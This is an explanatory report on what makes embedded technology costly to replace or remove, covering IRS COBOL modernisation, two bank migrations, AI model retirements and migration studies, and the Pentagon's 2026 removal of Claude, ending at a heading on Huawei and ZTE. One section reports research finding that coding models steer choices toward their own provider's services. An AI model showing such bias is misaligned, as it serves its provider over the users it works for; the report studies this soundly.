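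Agencies gave planned completion dates for the eleven systems ranging from September 2026 to 2031. GAO suggested that Congress require plans for such systems, because the White House budget office had not acted on a similar recommendation from almost a decade earlier. As of February 2026, Congress had passed no such law.

Because GAO set out to find the worst cases, its lists can't show how often replacement succeeds. For the 2019 report, the same agencies supplied 94 examples of modernisation projects they had completed in the previous five years and considered successful. The agencies chose which projects to include, so these examples don't give a success rate either. But they show that the government replaces or updates old software fairly regularly, and that the systems on GAO's lists are unusually hard to modernise.

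Organisations can also introduce new systems without shutting down the old ones. In 2015 the IRS set up a programme to consolidate more than 60 systems for managing taxpayers' cases. By September 2024 it had spent $634 million on the programme. A year later it had not shut down any of the old systems, according to TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025). The agency's investment plan has since listed one older case-management product, Entellitrak, as retired during fiscal 2025.

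### The Individual Master File

The IRS has tried to replace the Individual Master File (IMF) twice. Its first attempt, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), began processing the simplest tax returns in 2004. The IRS planned to move taxpayers to CADE in groups, from simple cases to complicated ones, until none remained on the IMF. By 2009 CADE handled tens of millions of returns, but the complicated cases were still on the IMF, so the IRS was maintaining two systems. It abandoned the approach and started again with CADE 2.

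The new plan was to build one database for all individual taxpayers and retire the IMF by January 2014. The first phase finished in July 2014, two years late. It established the database, but it also changed the IMF to update accounts daily instead of weekly, so taxpayers got refunds sooner. This was one of the main benefits of modernisation, and getting it while the old system was still in place probably made retiring that system less urgent.

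Between 2016 and 2019 the IRS revised the programme's cost, schedule or scope seven times. In 2019 its chief information officer said the project had been too broad and complex, and the agency decided to replace only the IMF's core functions. It later again aimed to retire the whole system, but kept changing the target date.

| When | Target for replacing the IMF |
|---|---|
| March 2011 | January 2014 |
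| June 2021 | 2030 |
| September 2022 | Unknown, with key work suspended |
| April 2023 | Fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | Unknown, with all modernisation programmes paused |

Officials told GAO that the 2022 suspension happened because they had moved staff and money to higher priorities. Technical obstacles had little to do with it. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that Congress had varied the funding for IRS modernisation partly because it worried about repeated overruns, delays and failures. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) reported that even the 2028 date was optimistic by the agency's own projections.

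In early 2025 the IRS also lost many of the IT staff it needed. Its IT division lost 450 employees in February and put 48 senior staff on leave in March, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). In June the agency showed GAO a draft plan to replace its 23 modernisation programmes with nine new initiatives.

Work on the IMF nevertheless continued. The new processing engine has handled two critical runs live since mid-2025, more than nine years after that project began. The IRS has also converted several programs that prepare transactions for posting, and has used AI tools to make the converted code run better. Other such programs are still in assembly language, and work on the runs that finalise accounts has not begun. The section on tax accounts in the agency's latest investment plan gives no date for retiring the IMF.

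By September 2020 the IRS had spent $1.47 billion on developing CADE 2, nearly four times its original estimate for the first two phases. By September 2024 its spending on replacing the Individual Master File (IMF) had reached $2 billion. Operating and maintaining the IMF cost $14 million in fiscal 2020, so $2 billion would cover about 140 years at that rate. The true running cost is somewhat higher, because the IRS budgets for its mainframes separately. Still, lower running costs alone could hardly justify the project.

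### Two bank migrations

TSB, a British bank, had a pressing reason to move because it was still paying its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, to run its accounts on the Lloyds system. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, built a replacement platform, and TSB transferred most of its business to it over a single weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed almost at once. Up to 1.9 million customers could not get into their accounts online, and the problems also disrupted branches and telephone banking. TSB did not return to normal until December.

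The failure cost the bank £330 million in 2018, including compensation, fraud losses and extra staff, and about 80,000 customers moved their accounts elsewhere. In 2022 British regulators fined it £48.65 million.

TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm's 2019 review found that the platform was not ready for the bank's full customer base, and that the Sabadell subsidiary responsible for the platform was not ready to run it. Engineers had tested performance at only one of the two data centres. When the project fell behind, the bank set a new date about four months after the original, although some work was as much as seven months late. The directors did not ask why the new date was realistic. The review also criticised the decision to move nearly everything at once.

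Commonwealth Bank of Australia successfully replaced its core system, but the work took about five years and cost around A$1.1 billion. In 2008 the bank had announced a four-year programme with the software company SAP and the consultancy Accenture, at a planned cost of A$580 million. It moved its products across in stages, so staff could find faults in one group of accounts before moving the next.

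The Australian project ran about 90% over budget and took a year longer than planned. The bank could absorb both because it made a profit of roughly A$7 billion in 2012 and, since it was replacing its own system, didn't have to pay a competitor for every month of delay. TSB was much smaller and had a strong incentive to leave Lloyds quickly. Two cases can't prove which difference mattered most, but the Slaughter and May findings point to the single weekend and the unrealistic timetable. TSB could have chosen differently on both, and neither had much to do with the age of the system it was leaving.

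### Unable to replace, or without enough reason

The IMF's history is weak evidence that some old systems are impossible to replace. The new engine now does some of the IMF's hardest work, and the IRS suspended the project in 2022 to free staff for other priorities. Commonwealth Bank replaced a system that its whole business relied on. A system is irreplaceable only if its owner could not build and switch to a successor even with ample money, time and political support, and none of these cases meets that test.

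More often, COBOL systems survive because their owners haven't had enough reason to replace them. The IRS's Individual Master File met all its performance targets in fiscal 2019 and 2020. Agencies told GAO that they weigh a system's risks, importance, cost and performance before deciding to modernise it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs said that replacing some systems would cost more than maintaining them. In such cases the switching cost exceeds the saving and, as with the mainframes Greenstein studied, much of that cost lies in the software. AI tools that convert COBOL could make replacement worthwhile by lowering that cost.

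A system can move from one group towards the other while its owner waits. Each year more of the people who know the code retire, and programmers add more rules that a replacement would have to reproduce. A reason to leave may also appear suddenly, such as a security flaw that nobody can repair, when a replacement would take ten years. An owner who was right to wait each year could still run out of time to replace the system safely.

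In all these projects, the old system kept working while engineers built its successor. The IRS could miss its 2014 target because the Individual Master File continued to issue refunds, and TSB could have stayed on Lloyds' system longer, at a price. An organisation that had to switch off the old system first would have needed another way to do the work in the meantime.

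## Which features of an AI integration make it costly to take out?

The owner of a COBOL system can keep it running until a replacement works, but a company that rents an AI model over the internet often can't, because the provider decides when to shut the model off. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days (Kim, 2026, *When the Model Retires*).

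These retirements force many replacements, some of which leave a public record. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The amount of new code depended heavily on what people had built around the model. The applications that changed most used agents (AI systems that work through a task in several steps, using other software), stored documents or further training.

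| What the application used | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or other tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| A model trained further on the owner's data | 14 | 693 |

The last row is based on only 62 changes, and the search also picked up some unrelated ones. Among the changes that two people confirmed by hand, the median was 7 lines for the simplest applications and between 224 and 411 for the others. More than three-quarters of the applications were of the simplest kind, so most replacements were tiny. But line counts don't include the testing, approval and retraining that an insurer would also have to pay for.

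### Interfaces, prompts and tests

Every provider has its own interface, the set of commands and formats that other software uses to access its models. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* notes that models also differ in how much text they accept and how reliably they produce output that another program can read. These differences make a model harder to replace, but they hardly affect removing it without a replacement, since nobody has to rewrite a connection that is no longer needed.

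An organisation can measure this feature by counting the places where its code names a model or uses something only one provider offers. In Kim's data, 94% of applications had the model's name written into the code, and a quarter needed the name changed in three or more files. Some programmers add a layer of software that translates one set of commands for several providers. Kim concludes that such a layer reduces the work of changing models, but the median change was 20 lines in applications with a layer and 8 in those without. The applications with a layer may have been more complicated.

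Only 8% of the changes that named a new model switched to a different provider, although a forced replacement is probably the easiest time to leave. Another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Many owners may have been content to stay, so the low figure does not prove lock-in.

Prompts, the written instructions a model receives with each request, are harder to move than interfaces because nothing marks the words that depend on a particular model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search product called Tursio, which calls AI models about 33 times for each query. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model the company wrote them for, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The old prompts left some rules unstated, and GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally instead of inferring what the writer meant. Rewriting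 the prompts raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%.

The loss can be larger. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt carried over from an old model with the best prompt found for the new one. On a set of programming problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.3% with GPT-4o's best prompt and 98.4% with its own. A Llama model scored 68.7% with GPT-5's best prompt, about 11 points less than with its own. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts among eleven models and found that they usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, with an average change of −1.4%.

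Verint, which sells customer-service software, had an easier time when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on other models and that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. Verint expected its two chosen replacements to match or beat the old model's quality at a lower cost. Its prompt had one fairly clear job, answering from supplied documents, whereas Tursio's prompts had to turn loosely worded questions into exact database commands, which may explain why only Tursio had to rewrite its prompts.

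Verint still had to test, and average scores are a poor test because they can hide questions on which a new model does worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points between models and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Between 12% and 24% of questions changed, depending on the upgrade and the subject. Even where the average rose, the newer model did worse on up to 8.3% of questions. An insurer could therefore install a model that is better on average and find that it mishandles a type of claim the old one got right.

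When software reads a model's output, the format can matter as much as the content. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same when the marking ignored small differences in format. Someone reading a letter would not notice such differences, but a payment program might reject the output.

Agents also have to follow their owner's rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared three models, which each followed their rules at least 93% of the time under pressure to break them. Moving an agent between models changed that rate by 3.3 percentage points for one pair and 2.5 for another, but did not change it significantly for the third. These shifts are small, but if compliance fell by 2.5 points, an agent that settles 3,000 claims a day would break a rule on 75 more of them.

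Prompts can also make removal harder if they contain rules that nobody has written down elsewhere. Staff taking over from the AI would have to work out the rules from the prompt, much as IRS programmers had to work out tax rules from old code. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts without owners, tests or explanations, including phrases whose purpose everyone has forgotten. *PromptDebt* (2025) examined shortcuts that programmers had acknowledged in their own code and found that prompts were the most common problem specific to language models. A practical measure is the share of prompts that have a named owner, a current test and a plain statement of what each rule is for.

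### Memory and further training

An agent that works on a claim for months needs a memory outside the model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested what happens when one model takes over another's memory. The study used two small models, Llama and Qwen, and 48 invented histories with 160 questions about each.

When the models kept free-form notes, accuracy depended on which model had written them. Qwen answered 47.2% of questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's. Llama did better with Qwen's notes (47.5%) than with its own (37.6%). Llama's notes were worse mainly because they omitted more of the evidence. Accuracy barely changed when the models swapped records with fixed fields, such as a project's name and deadline.

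Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the inherited notes. Neither model ever recovered 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes when it worked from the inherited notes alone. With the original history, Qwen did so in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama never did, because it reached its output limit before finishing. A higher limit might have helped, but facts missing from the notes can't be recovered if the only original that contained them has been deleted.

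Many systems find stored passages using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Lists from different embedding models aren't comparable, even when they are the same length. Goyal and Ray gained 11.9 points of accuracy by converting a whole store to a newer embedding model, but only 5 by converting half of it, and the half-converted store produced no error message. Full conversion cost about 1.3 cents per history, so embeddings are a minor obstacle as long as the original text survives.

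Other stored material is tied more closely to its model. Some systems learn a set of numbers for each user instead of using written instructions. *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that these numbers become incompatible when the underlying model changes, and trains a converter to translate them. *Fine-tuning*, training a model further on an organisation's own examples, has to be redone on the new model.

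Keeping the full history can cause a different problem. When Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed models partway through shopping, travel-planning and search tasks in *New Model, Old Habits*, the new model tended to copy the old one's way of working. A larger Qwen model that inherited a smaller one's shopping history checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model did. In general, strong models did worse after taking over from weak ones, even when the weak model had got the same earlier tasks right.

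Giving the larger Qwen model summaries instead of the full history raised its average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score when it did all the work itself. Together with Goyal and Ray's results, this suggests keeping the original records for repairs but giving a new model only a summary of them. Otherwise, some of the old model's behaviour may persist after it is replaced.

How hard an AI is to remove depends on whether people can use what it has stored. Claims handlers can read notes and records, but not embeddings or the contents of a fine-tuned model. An organisation could test both replacement and removal by picking a hundred open claims and counting how many a new model, and then a person, can continue from the stored material.

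### Other programs that use the output

Machine-learning engineers noticed a less visible kind of dependence long before companies used chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea of technical debt, the future work that a quick solution creates, to systems that learn from data. The paper came from Google, where such systems were already common.

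"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" sums up one problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learning system combines its inputs, so changing one can alter the weight the system gives to all the others. Engineers therefore cannot improve one part and be sure the rest will behave as before. The paper also warns of *undeclared consumers*, programs that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge.

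Suppose an insurer's AI writes an estimated repair cost into each claim record. The finance department starts using the estimates to forecast how much cash it will need, and a fraud program uses them to flag unusual claims. Nobody tells the AI team. If a replacement model's estimates run 4% higher, the forecast rises and the fraud program flags different claims, even though each estimate may be reasonable. If the insurer removes the AI and the field goes blank, the forecast and the fraud program may both stop working.

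Undeclared consumers therefore raise the cost of both replacement and removal, usually by an amount the organisation can't know beforehand. It will find some of them in access logs. It can also withhold the output for an hour at a quiet time and see what fails, though that would miss a report run once a quarter. Some failures are also hard to notice. Kim found one application that identified every dog as a golden retriever after its model was gone.

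### Models that favour their own provider's services

An AI that writes software can also add to its owner's dependence. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave models 20 programming scenarios that each needed an outside service, such as file storage, translation or messaging. For each, several companies offered a comparable service. Ten models had ties to a company that sells such services: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or Microsoft through its partnership with OpenAI. Three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI had no such ties and served as controls.

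The measure of bias is the share of a model's choices that went to its own provider, minus that provider's share of the controls' choices. If a Google model chose Google 60% of the time and the controls chose it 45% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' share allows for the possibility that Google's service is simply the popular choice for a task.

Catal and colleagues collected 15,600 single pieces of code, and six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider. The bias was largest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2. When agents then wrote 2,000 projects of ten files each, all seven affiliated models favoured their own provider, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 39.2 points and Nova Pro by 30.8. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias. In agent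 work, it cut Nova Pro's bias from 51 points to about 11 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13 to nearly 20.

Early choices also tended to recur. When Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. Part of this may reflect a general preference for Google, which would produce the same pattern even if the first file didn't influence the rest.

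Catal and colleagues tested no Anthropic models. They did not investigate the cause of the bias, and they say their results are not evidence of intent, but the bias can create lock-in even if nobody intended it. When a programmer accepts code that works, the company starts using another Google service, and leaving Google becomes a little more expensive. These choices resemble the small early events in Arthur's model, except that they tend to favor one company.

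This bias matters for companies that hope to escape their software suppliers by having AI write their programs. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that such a company owns its code but still depends on outside AI infrastructure. The bias mostly affects replacement, since a company can stop using AI and keep its file storage. A company could measure the bias by listing the outside services in its AI-written code and counting how many a person deliberately chose.

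### Approval, contracts and delegated authority

An organisation may have to approve a new model before anyone can use it. Verint considered only models that had passed checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in the regions where its customers are. Eleven passed, but two of them then failed because they could not reliably produce the required format. No single model met every need, so Verint chose one for most work and another for processing files. On military networks, such as those on which the Pentagon used Claude, a new model also needs security clearance.

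The need for approval mainly delays replacing an AI, but it can also delay removing one if a regulator or customer has approved a process that includes it. The best measure of the delay is how long the last approval took, from request to permission, which an organisation should already have on file.

Contracts can raise the cost of both replacing an AI system and removing it. If an organisation has committed to spend a minimum amount with one provider, switching is more expensive because it must pay both providers until the commitment ends. Promises to customers affect removal more than replacement. An insurer that has promised to pay simple claims within an hour may be able to keep that promise with any of several models, but not with staff alone. An organisation could express these costs in money by adding its remaining spending commitments to the penalties it would owe for slower service.

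Staff also learn how a particular system behaves, including which of its answers they need to check. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to "transplant". The same is true of staff habits. This cost is usually modest and arises mostly when the system is replaced. An organisation can estimate it from the hours it spent training staff on the original system.

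The authority an organisation gives an AI probably affects how hard it is to remove more than any interface does. Suppose an AI system settles 3,000 claims a day, people check 5% of them, and each claim takes a person 20 minutes. The checking takes 50 hours a day, or about six people. Settling all the claims without the AI would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people. If the AI had only recommended decisions and people had made them, the organisation would still employ those 125 people.

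Replacement can run into the same shortage. A cautious insurer would not let a new model settle claims alone on its first day. If the old model is still available, the insurer can run both and compare their decisions. If the provider has switched it off, people must check the new model's work, and for the first few weeks the insurer might need nearly as many people as it would if it removed the AI entirely. The simplest measure of delegated authority is the share of decisions that take effect before a person sees them.

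### Fallback capacity and attachment

Fallback capacity, the staff's ability to do the work without AI, matters mainly for removal. It can decline even if nobody leaves, because people lose skills they don't practise. Counting the employees who once did the work will therefore overstate it. A drill measures it better. For one day, a team handles a sample of claims without AI while managers record the time taken, the errors and the questions nobody could answer.

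Users' attachment to an AI model can make it hard to replace, even when the new model does the same job. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they thought of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

OpenAI had complete control of its own product, and users had no code to rewrite, but the company still reversed its decision to replace the model after users protested. This is a small example of formal leverage exceeding usable leverage. The protests delayed the replacement by about six months. Employees may care less about a claims system than those users did about a companion, though staff who rely on an assistant all day could also resist losing it. An organisation can test this by offering the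 old and new systems side by side for a month and counting how many people stay with the old one.

### Scoring two integrations

An insurer might have two AI systems. One is a chatbot that drafts letters for employees to edit and send, and most of them still write some letters themselves. The other is a group of agents that has settled claims for five years. The agents keep free-form notes, pay most claims without human approval and run on software that AI wrote. The insurer has few experienced claims handlers left.

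The table scores each feature by how long it would delay a move to another provider's model, or a return to work without AI. A score of 0 means almost no delay, 1 means a delay of up to a month, 2 up to a year and 3 more than a year. The scores are rough judgements about imaginary systems, but an insurer could replace them with its own measurements.

Much of the work can happen in parallel, so the highest score in a column is a better guide to how long the job will take than the total. The insurer could replace or remove the chatbot within a month. It could replace the claims agents within a year, but removing them would take longer because it would first have to hire and train people. Most of the migration studies measure features in the top half of the table, which bear more on replacement than on removal.

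| Feature | Chatbot: replace | Chatbot: remove | Claims agents: replace | Claims agents: remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-specific interfaces | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompts and tests | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Memory, embeddings and fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Undeclared consumers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Provider's other services in AI-written code | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Approval and certification | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
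| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegated authority | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost fallback capacity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Attachment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

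## What happened when organisations were ordered to remove embedded technology?

Most organisations never learn how long it would take them to give up a working AI system, because nobody forces them to do it. In 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the US Department of Defense had to give up the Claude models it used to sort intelligence on classified networks. It had no comparable substitute on those networks, but it appears to have replaced the models in a little over seven months, sooner than several people close to the work had predicted. Rural telephone companies that had to replace Chinese-made equipment took far longer.

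### How Claude reached the classified networks

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (March 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but the other three companies' models ran only in unclassified settings. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes Claude as the only model on the military's classified systems, which it reached through a partnership with Palantir, a defence software company. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) counts two models on those systems but says only Claude was near the leading edge.

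Claude got there partly because it was convenient. A defence official told Defense One that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install on Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud and is also Anthropic's main cloud provider. Google ran its models on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft. Anthropic had also courted national-security officials more aggressively than its rivals had, according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials thought highly of Claude itself, so merit played a part, but an existing cloud contract also gave it a head start, much as small early events do in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

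Other software soon came to depend on Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers data from many sources to help the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March that Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir's Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion.

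The military used Claude mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them, according to a person familiar with its military uses cited in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days.

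However, Claude had little authority to act on its own. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and could not set off a weapon. It was therefore less deeply integrated than an AI that settles insurance claims without human approval, even though the work was far more dangerous.

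The Pentagon did not know how much it depended on Claude. Shortly before the order, it was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled warning Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department might be relying on one software provider with no alternative. He called it a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership, according to Fortune (2026).

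### The order and its moving deadline

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept any limit beyond the law. On 27 February, Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already part of its military platforms. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

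According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), a federal judge in California struck down the wider blacklist in August but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one in a separate case to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a risk.

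Hegseth described the six months as time for Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). So he was asking for a replacement from the start, and nobody proposed that the military work without AI.

The deadline then moved twice. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, sent two nearly identical memos about a month apart, each giving the military 180 days from the date of that memo. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from the memos.

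| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors, 9 July | 1 September |

Passing the order down the hierarchy also took up much of the time before the deadline. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. When the research laboratory wrote to its contractors in July, they had less than eight weeks to find and remove every Anthropic product from their systems, although some had already heard about the deadline.

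Commanders could ask to keep Claude for longer, but only Davies could approve this, and only for critical national-security work with no viable alternative. She expected to do so in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Her first memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

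Some of the delay came from people waiting to see whether the order would last, not from the difficulty of replacing Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle, according to a March Reuters report in Air Force Times. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and withdrawing from Anthropic in a way that would let them return. Waiting was reasonable if the order might not last, since anyone who moved promptly might pay to move twice.

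### Forecasts and results

Most forecasters expected replacement to be slow or difficult. People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might wait three months or longer to get a tool that powerful back on its classified networks, and that replacing it could take 12 months or more. A Pentagon official conceded that a quick replacement would be difficult because rival companies "are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

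In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A more hopeful defence official told Defense One that other leading models would be widely available on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, before the summer.

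Substitutes arrived quickly. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's declaration. Bloomberg's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that at the start of March the Pentagon began testing OpenAI's and Google's models with 25 people in its five overseas commands who already used AI heavily. By 20 March the Marine Corps had said it would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

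On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with a larger group of technology companies to put their AI on classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or amount of work, and the remaining work could easily include the hardest cases.

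The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of that report, says the removal missed its original end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude.

Maven seems to have moved off Claude earlier than the rest. Michael said the move happened "months ago", which would mean by about July. Bloomberg was still describing Maven as heavily reliant on Claude in late May, so the move would have taken roughly three to five months from the order. That timing depends on Michael's account, and he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to show that the Pentagon could do without the company.

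Even the whole withdrawal took only a little over seven months, far less than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18. His estimate may still be right for an ordinary certification, since he was describing how long the process normally takes, not how long it would take if the defence secretary demanded a result. The people who spoke to reporters in February and March also mostly liked Claude and did not want to lose it, which may have influenced their forecasts. The Defense One sources' lower figure of three months holds up better, because a comparable tool seems to have been working on classified networks within a few months.

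### What the replacement cost

Agencies that had built little on Claude stopped using it within days. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been using Anthropic's products to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*) that they moved to other tools easily. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude shortly after Trump's announcement and expected no disruption, because it had only been testing it.

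The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, had thousands of users, but its designers had built it to work with several models. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that by early March StateChat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new model's knowledge stopped at May 2024, about a year earlier than the old one's. Losing a year of events matters to a department that deals with foreign affairs, though the loss would not appear in any budget.

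At the Pentagon, too, swapping models was simple, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. The technical work lay in everything around the model. Operators had to rearrange the data they fed into it and change how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In the Pentagon's own tests, the models responded differently to the same prompts, and testers got the best results by varying the prompts for each model. Tursio, the business search company, had the same experience when it moved its prompts between models.

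Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it, which was difficult because software companies often build on one another's products. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used Claude in its cybersecurity centre through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through AWS. FedScoop checked the published AI inventories of 20 civilian agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half. The true number was probably higher, since the Treasury's inventory left out Claude even though a hundred of its engineers used it. Google's engineers had warned about the same problem of undeclared consumers within a single company.

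Certification took more time than engineering. Any new model had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The forecasts seem to have been most wrong about this step. The Pentagon controls its own approvals, so leaders who badly wanted a replacement could prioritise its review, which an insurer that needs a regulator's permission can't do. Officials have not explained how they shortened the process, and a hurried review might have missed weaknesses that will show up later.

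Habits were harder to measure. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, including searches of large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Others had spent months learning which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep watching for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones, so more errors might go unnoticed in the early months.

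Users seem to have adapted better than expected. By May, the official who described the tests to Bloomberg had seen less resistance to other models than the Pentagon had feared. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, though in March an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Models improved over those six months, so both accounts could be accurate, but the Pentagon has not published the test results that might show whether they are.

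Another official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The difference is weak evidence of how hard Claude is to replace, because the official blamed it on features missing from GenAI.mil. Users could not build agents on the platform, connect it to other software or use it in their email. A better model would not have added these features, and their absence was unrelated to the ban.

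None of these officials gave a total cost in money. Saunders called the expense of replacing the models substantial but did not estimate it, and the thousands of people who lost working time had no reason to record it. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals and left soldiers with an inferior tool. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers, which should make the next replacement cheaper.

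### Huawei and ZTE

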